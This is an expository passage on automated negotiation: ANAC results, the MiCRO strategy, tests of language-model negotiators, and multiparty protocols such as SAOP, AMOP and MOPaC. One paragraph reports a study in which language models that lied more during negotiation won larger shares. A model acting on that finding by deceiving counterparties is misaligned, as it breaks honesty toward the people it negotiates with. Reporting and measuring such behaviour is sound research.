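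De Jonge tested MiCRO on ANAC's two-party scenarios with additive utility functions, where it outperformed the strongest entrants from the 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 competitions. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) attributes this result to regularities in the scenarios.

The café example suggests what such a regularity looks like. MiCRO counts offers and ignores how much value a side gives up with each one. This works well when both sides give up similar amounts as they go down their lists. But suppose the machine comes in ten colours, the dealer doesn't care which one it sells, and the café badly wants red. The dealer can make ten different offers without giving anything up, by changing only the colour. If the café uses MiCRO, it will answer each with a new offer, and nearly every one will be worse for the café than the last. An agent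 that recognised the dealer's indifference could refuse to concede in return.

MiCRO also does not account for the deadline. It can go through a long list of deals if the agents exchange thousands of offers, but with few rounds and many possible deals, it might still be near the top of its list when time runs out.

De Jonge concluded that researchers should stop using these scenarios as a standard benchmark because they are too simple. A win in them is poor evidence that an opponent model is useful, though his result doesn't show that opponent models are useless. A designer who claims that a complicated agent works well in these scenarios should at least show that it beats MiCRO. The example scenarios in the 2026 template still include Laptop, Grocery and Nice or Die, from the 2011 competition.

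ANAC has changed more than the research that uses its early scenarios. In 2025, the center agent had to judge a deal by its effect on later ones, so a fixed list of deals for a single negotiation no longer described its problem. In 2026, an agent without an opponent model received none of the extra point. MiCRO in its original form has no such model, so it would have lost the whole point to any opponent with a working one. ANAC also publishes entrants' code, so outsiders can run this kind of test on past winners.

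Simple methods have continued to do well in a harder setting, ANAC's Supply Chain Management League, where agents run factories and negotiate with many suppliers and customers at once. Aydoğan and colleagues report that in 2025, for the second year running, the winners relied on rules tailored to the simulation instead of complex opponent models. In the simpler of the league's two tracks, the previous year's winner scored 1.0915, slightly above the three new agents that shared first place. In each earlier year since 2020, all the finalists had beaten the previous year's winner. Entrants may be running out of easy improvements in this simulation, whose rules had not changed since 2024.

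ANAC's two-party contests also leave out the rivals who may take an agent's customers in real markets. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues simulated a freight market in which nine conventional agents represented shippers and nine represented carriers. Every shipper negotiated a price with every carrier, and a matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. One carrier agent, which had learned to negotiate in isolated two-party sessions, secured a shipment in 62% of negotiations in a balanced market but in only 16% when shippers were scarce. It was still holding out for good prices while other carriers undercut it, a weakness that a tournament of isolated negotiations would not have revealed.

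### Language models under alternating offers

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also entered nine language models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, in the freight market. The two sides alternated for at most 12 turns, six each. The rules were stricter than plain AOP because an agent could not take back a concession, and any illegal offer ended that negotiation without a deal.

The researchers compared the language models with the two strongest conventional agents. One chose the price with the highest expected value, based on the trend in the opponent's offers, and the other had learned to imitate it. The language models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The best of them, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had the highest average profit of the 12 agents compared on the shipper side, but its lead was not statistically significant.

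These results provide little evidence about the strongest current models, because all nine models ran on a single workstation and several belong to model families from 2024. A version of DeepSeek-R1 secured a match in only 2.5% of negotiations because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit on that hardware, so its low rate does not necessarily mean that it bargains poorly. Speed still matters when a negotiator has to answer in time, though, and the conventional agents were fast.

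Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested whether the protocol itself helps language models in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* They had two models negotiate in free conversation, under structured alternating offers, and under the same rules with a program that checked each message and repaired any that broke them before delivery. Each model completed 30 trials per condition. With structured offers, both models always reached agreement. In free conversation they did so in about 97% and 93% of trials, a difference of one deal for one model and two for the other. An earlier analysis had shown a much larger gap, mainly because the software missed some agreements reached in conversation. Structured offers make it much easier to tell whether two agents have a deal, which may matter more than the small rise in agreements. The checking program also made outcomes less variable for both models.

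An agent can lie about its preferences even with a fixed turn order and a message checker. *PieArena* (2026) measured how often language models lied when they negotiated with one another, using other models as judges and checking their judgments against human ones. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the value. A one-unit increase in the gap between their lie rates went with a share 3.23 percentage points larger. Some other difference between the models could explain part of this correlation. The result still fits the premise of ANAC's deception league, although agents there can mislead only through their offers, whereas language models can also lie in words.

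## How does the protocol work with three or more parties?

With two parties, only one party can reply to an offer, and its acceptance closes the deal. With three or more, the rules must specify who replies, whose acceptance counts, and whether an acceptance still holds if another party makes a counteroffer.

Rubinstein's two-player game has a single equilibrium, but if three or more players must all agree and are patient enough, every possible division of the sum can be an equilibrium outcome. Okbay (2012), in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*, credits this result to Shaked. Suppose three players have a discount factor of 0.9 and all expect player 3 to get everything, but player 1 proposes to keep 20% and give the others 40% each. If player 2 expects to be rewarded for refusing with the whole sum in the next round, refusing is worth 90% now, more than the 40% offered, so player 2 refuses.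 Whenever player 1 tries to keep something, at least one of the others gets less than half and would refuse if they had the same expectation. Against a single opponent, player 1 could offer 91% and keep 9%, because even the whole sum would be worth only 90% to the opponent after a round's delay.

Game theorists can restore a single equilibrium by changing the game. Kaptein's *A Survey on Multilateral Negotiation Models with Alternating Offers Protocol* lists several ways, such as letting players who accept their shares leave with them, fixing a last round, or allowing only strategies that ignore earlier offers. The last restriction would rule out tit-for-tat and opponent models, which many negotiating agents use.

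### One offer at a time

SAOP stays as close as possible to the rules of AOP. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a protocol in which the parties act in a fixed order, with one turn each per round. The first party makes an offer that all the others see. The next party can accept it, make a counteroffer or walk away. If it accepts, the same offer passes to the following party, while a counteroffer replaces it.

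With n parties, an offer becomes the agreement once the other n − 1 have accepted it in succession. Making an offer counts as accepting it. If any party walks away or time runs out, the negotiation ends without a deal. With two parties, one acceptance is enough, so the rules are the same as AOP's.

Suppose the café and the dealer need a fitter to connect the espresso machine on the day it arrives. The fitter's fee is fixed, so the fitter cares only about the date. The turn order is café, dealer, fitter.

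- The café offers €800 and one week. The dealer replaces this with €1,000 and one week. The fitter accepts, then the café accepts, and all three have a deal.
- In another negotiation, the fitter has no free days for the next two weeks. The café offers €900 and one week, and the dealer accepts. The fitter then proposes €900 and three weeks, which cancels the dealer's acceptance. If the café repeats its original offer, the dealer is free to refuse it and ask for €1,000.

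An acceptance is therefore provisional until the last party agrees. In the second negotiation, the dealer has revealed that it would accept €900 but has no deal. The order of turns also affects what the parties learn. In the first negotiation, the dealer replaced the café's opening offer before the fitter could respond, so the café never found out whether the fitter would have accepted it.

Most earlier protocols for several parties relied on a mediator, which SAOP does not need. Aydoğan and colleagues also discuss a much freer protocol by de Jonge and Sierra. Any agent can make or withdraw an offer at any moment, and a deal exists once all of them propose the same thing. This is closer to how people negotiate, but without fixed turns, an agent has to guess whether a silent party is waiting or has left.

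### Voting on several offers

Aydoğan and colleagues also designed an alternative, the alternating multiple offers protocol (AMOP). Every party makes an offer, and then they all vote on each offer in turn. The first offer that everyone accepts becomes the agreement. If no offer is accepted by everyone, a new round begins. The parties cannot walk away from the negotiation.

Under AMOP, the café would have learned what both the dealer and the fitter thought of its opening offer, but this extra information takes many more messages. With three parties, a full round of SAOP has three actions, while a round of AMOP has up to 12 (three offers and up to nine votes). With n parties, a round has n actions under SAOP and up to n + n² under AMOP.

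To compare the protocols, Aydoğan and colleagues ran negotiations between three copies of a Conceder agent. The agent's target utility was 1 − √t, where t is the fraction of time that has passed, so it fell to 0.5 after a quarter of the time. The agent picked its offers arbitrarily from deals within 0.05 of the target. The ten scenarios had 216 to 2,304 possible deals. Five were cooperative, with many deals that suited everyone, and five were competitive. Each negotiation had a three-minute limit. They ran each scenario ten times with each of the six orderings of the agents, for a total of 600 negotiations per protocol.

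SAOP produced higher social welfare in every scenario, by 0.06 to 0.35 out of a maximum of 3. The researchers measured fairness by the product of the three utilities, which favours even outcomes. For example, utilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same sum as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, but their product is three times as large. The table averages the results over the five scenarios of each type.

| | SAOP | AMOP |
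| --- | --- | --- |
| Social welfare, cooperative | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| Social welfare, competitive | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Product of utilities, cooperative | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Product of utilities, competitive | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The time limit probably explains much of this. The agents completed about 15,000 rounds under SAOP but only 3,000 under AMOP, where voting used up time while the agents' targets kept falling. They made between 22,500 and 45,000 offers per negotiation under SAOP and 9,000 under AMOP, so under SAOP they had more chances to find a good deal before they conceded too far. Aydoğan and colleagues proposed repeating the test with a limit on rounds instead of time.

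The choice of agent also favoured SAOP. A Conceder that picks arbitrarily among offers near a target does not use information about what the others would accept, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of voting without letting the agents benefit from it.

Festen (2018), in *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols*, repeated the comparison with three stronger agents, all prize-winners at ANAC 2015. The agents negotiated over a railway scenario with 655,360 possible deals, too many for them to sort. Festen ran 999 negotiations per protocol, again with a three-minute limit, and every one ended in agreement.

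This time AMOP did slightly better. Festen measured how far each agreement fell short of three ideal deals. The average shortfall in the product of utilities was 0.115 under AMOP and 0.118 under SAOP. For the utility of the worst-off party it was 0.203 against 0.205, and for the sum of utilities 0.212 against 0.218. Festen had expected SAOP to do better on the sum because it encourages agents to concede. Agents made offers much faster under SAOP, at 141 per second compared with 43 under AMOP, but they did not get better deals.

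The differences are too small to make AMOP the better protocol. Festen reports that they are statistically significant, but averages the absolute differences between paired negotiations, which gives a positive number even if neither protocol has an advantage. For the sum of utilities, this average is also smaller than the difference between the two means, which is arithmetically impossible.

Agents using AMOP needed fewer offers to agree, with a median of 48 compared with 125. Festen took this as a sign that their offers were better. But they took almost as long to agree, an average of 147 seconds compared with 150, so they may have made fewer offers because AMOP is slower.

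Festen's results weaken the case that SAOP leads to better deals, because SAOP's clear advantage disappeared with better agents and a larger scenario. They don't show how useful the votes could be, since the three agents were written for SAOP and Festen had to adapt them. The stronger argument for SAOP is that it is simple and designers can easily convert agents written for AOP.

### Three-party negotiation in ANAC

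ANAC used SAOP for negotiations between three agents from 2015 to 2018. Fujita, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), in *The Sixth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC 2015)*, report that 24 teams entered in 2015. The ten scenarios had between 5 and 65,536 possible deals. One prize category was for an agent's own utility and the other was for the product of all three agents' utilities. Atlas3, from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, won the first by 0.481 to 0.471 and the second by 0.324 to 0.322.

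In 2017, the same agents met five times in each scenario and could use limited records of their earlier meetings. PonPokoAgent won on individual utility, averaging 0.75, without using these records. Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues (2021) report in *ANAC 2017* that it chose one of five concession patterns at random at the start of each negotiation, which made it hard for opponents to predict from experience. The runner-up, CaduceusDC16, decided whether to accept and what to offer by majority vote among successful agents from previous years.

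In the 2018 ANAC, three agents again negotiated under SAOP with private preferences. Aydogan, Fujita and colleagues (2019) report in *ANAC 2018* that most of the winning agents combined several ways of choosing offers and took account of their opponents' preferences and strategies.

MiCRO, the simple strategy that beat leading entrants in two-party scenarios, needed some changes before it could compete with these agents. The original makes a new offer only if its opponent has made at least as many different offers. With two opponents, MiCRO needs a rule for whose offers to count. In *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) made it follow the opponent that has made fewer. If it followed the one that had made more, two copies of MiCRO would keep conceding in response to each other while a third agent conceded nothing, and they might end up with a deal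 that suited only the third agent.

This created another difficulty. Suppose agents A, B and C all use this version, and A and C have each made five different offers while B has made four. A repeats an old offer while it waits for B to catch up. B prefers that offer to the one it was about to make, so it accepts. C rejects the offer and, also waiting for B, repeats one of its own old offers. No agent has made a new offer, and this can continue indefinitely.

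The solution was to count the deals an agent has accepted along with those it has proposed. Accepting then raises B's count to five, so A and C are ready to concede again. The original MiCRO didn't need this rule because the first acceptance ends a two-party negotiation.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues tested the new version against the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018 in ten scenarios from 2015. They left out the 2016 winner, Caduceus, because it didn't run on their platform. They tried all 20 groups of three, including groups with several copies of the same agent, and all six ways of assigning the utility functions.

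| Agent | Average utility | Average utility when it reached a deal | Negotiations with a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
| PonPokoAgent | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

The researchers acknowledge that MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may not be statistically significant. Still, MiCRO, which has no opponent model, matched or beat three past winners. This suggests that these three-party scenarios are also a poor test of opponent modelling.

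The researchers also looked for groups in which no agent could gain by switching to one of the other three strategies. They found two: three copies of MiCRO, which averaged 0.837 each, and three of PonPokoAgent, which averaged 0.746. An agent that switched to MiCRO in the PonPokoAgent group would get 0.744, only slightly less. However, against one MiCRO and one PonPokoAgent, MiCRO averaged 0.631, the lowest of the four strategies, while AgreeableAgent2018 averaged 0.701. A third tough negotiator may do badly in such a group because any one of the three can prevent a deal.

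### When one party can block a deal

Under SAOP, a party can block every agreement by making a counteroffer at each turn, or end the negotiation for everyone by walking away. This gives each party an incentive to be stubborn. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) studies a game in which players can announce that they will reject anything below a certain share, and each announcement has some chance of binding. If agreement must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the available value. Efficient equilibria exist only if announcements are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players.

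Many group decisions do not need everyone's consent. Murukannaiah and Jonker (2022) give the examples of a meeting that can go ahead without a few people, political parties forming a coalition government, and friends who split into groups to rent flats. Their Multiple Offers Protocol for Multilateral Negotiations with Partial Consensus (MOPaC) lets some parties make a deal without the rest.

Each party has a number called its power, such as its number of seats in parliament, and the organiser sets the minimum total power for a deal. As in AMOP, all parties make offers and then vote on them. A party that accepts an offer also states the smallest and largest total power of a group it would join. After seeing the votes, everyone votes again in an opt-in phase, where parties can accept offers they rejected before but can't withdraw an acceptance or lower the minimum they set. A group can make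 a deal if all its members accepted the same offer and its total power is within every member's limits. The group with the most power gets its deal, with ties broken at random.

For example, suppose parties A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 seats, and a government needs 51. A proposes a programme and will only join a group with 51 to 80 seats. C accepts with limits of 51 and 100, and B rejects. A and C could now govern with 65 seats. In the opt-in phase, B accepts with the same limits as C, while A and C keep their votes. All three together would exceed A's maximum, so the largest possible group is A and B, with 75 seats. B therefore replaces C in government, even though C supported the programme from the start.

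What happens next depends on the purpose of the negotiation. If the parties are arranging a meeting or forming a government, the negotiation ends and the remaining parties get nothing. If they are looking for people to share a flat with, the remaining parties can form their own groups or keep negotiating. An earlier report, also titled *MOPaC* (Murukannaiah, Jonker and Pasman, 2021), describes a software version in which the others continue if one party walks away.

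Partial consensus makes the process more complicated. A round with three parties can involve three offers and 18 votes, compared with nine votes in AMOP. The simplest way to find the winning group is to check every possible group for every offer. There are four possible groups with three parties but 1,013 with ten parties, which Murukannaiah and Jonker consider about the practical limit for this method. They did not test MOPaC experimentally, so it is unclear whether agents would get better results from it than from SAOP. MOPaC also does not help when a deal needs every party. If the café refuses to buy the machine, there is no sale, even if the dealer and the fitter agree on a price and a date.
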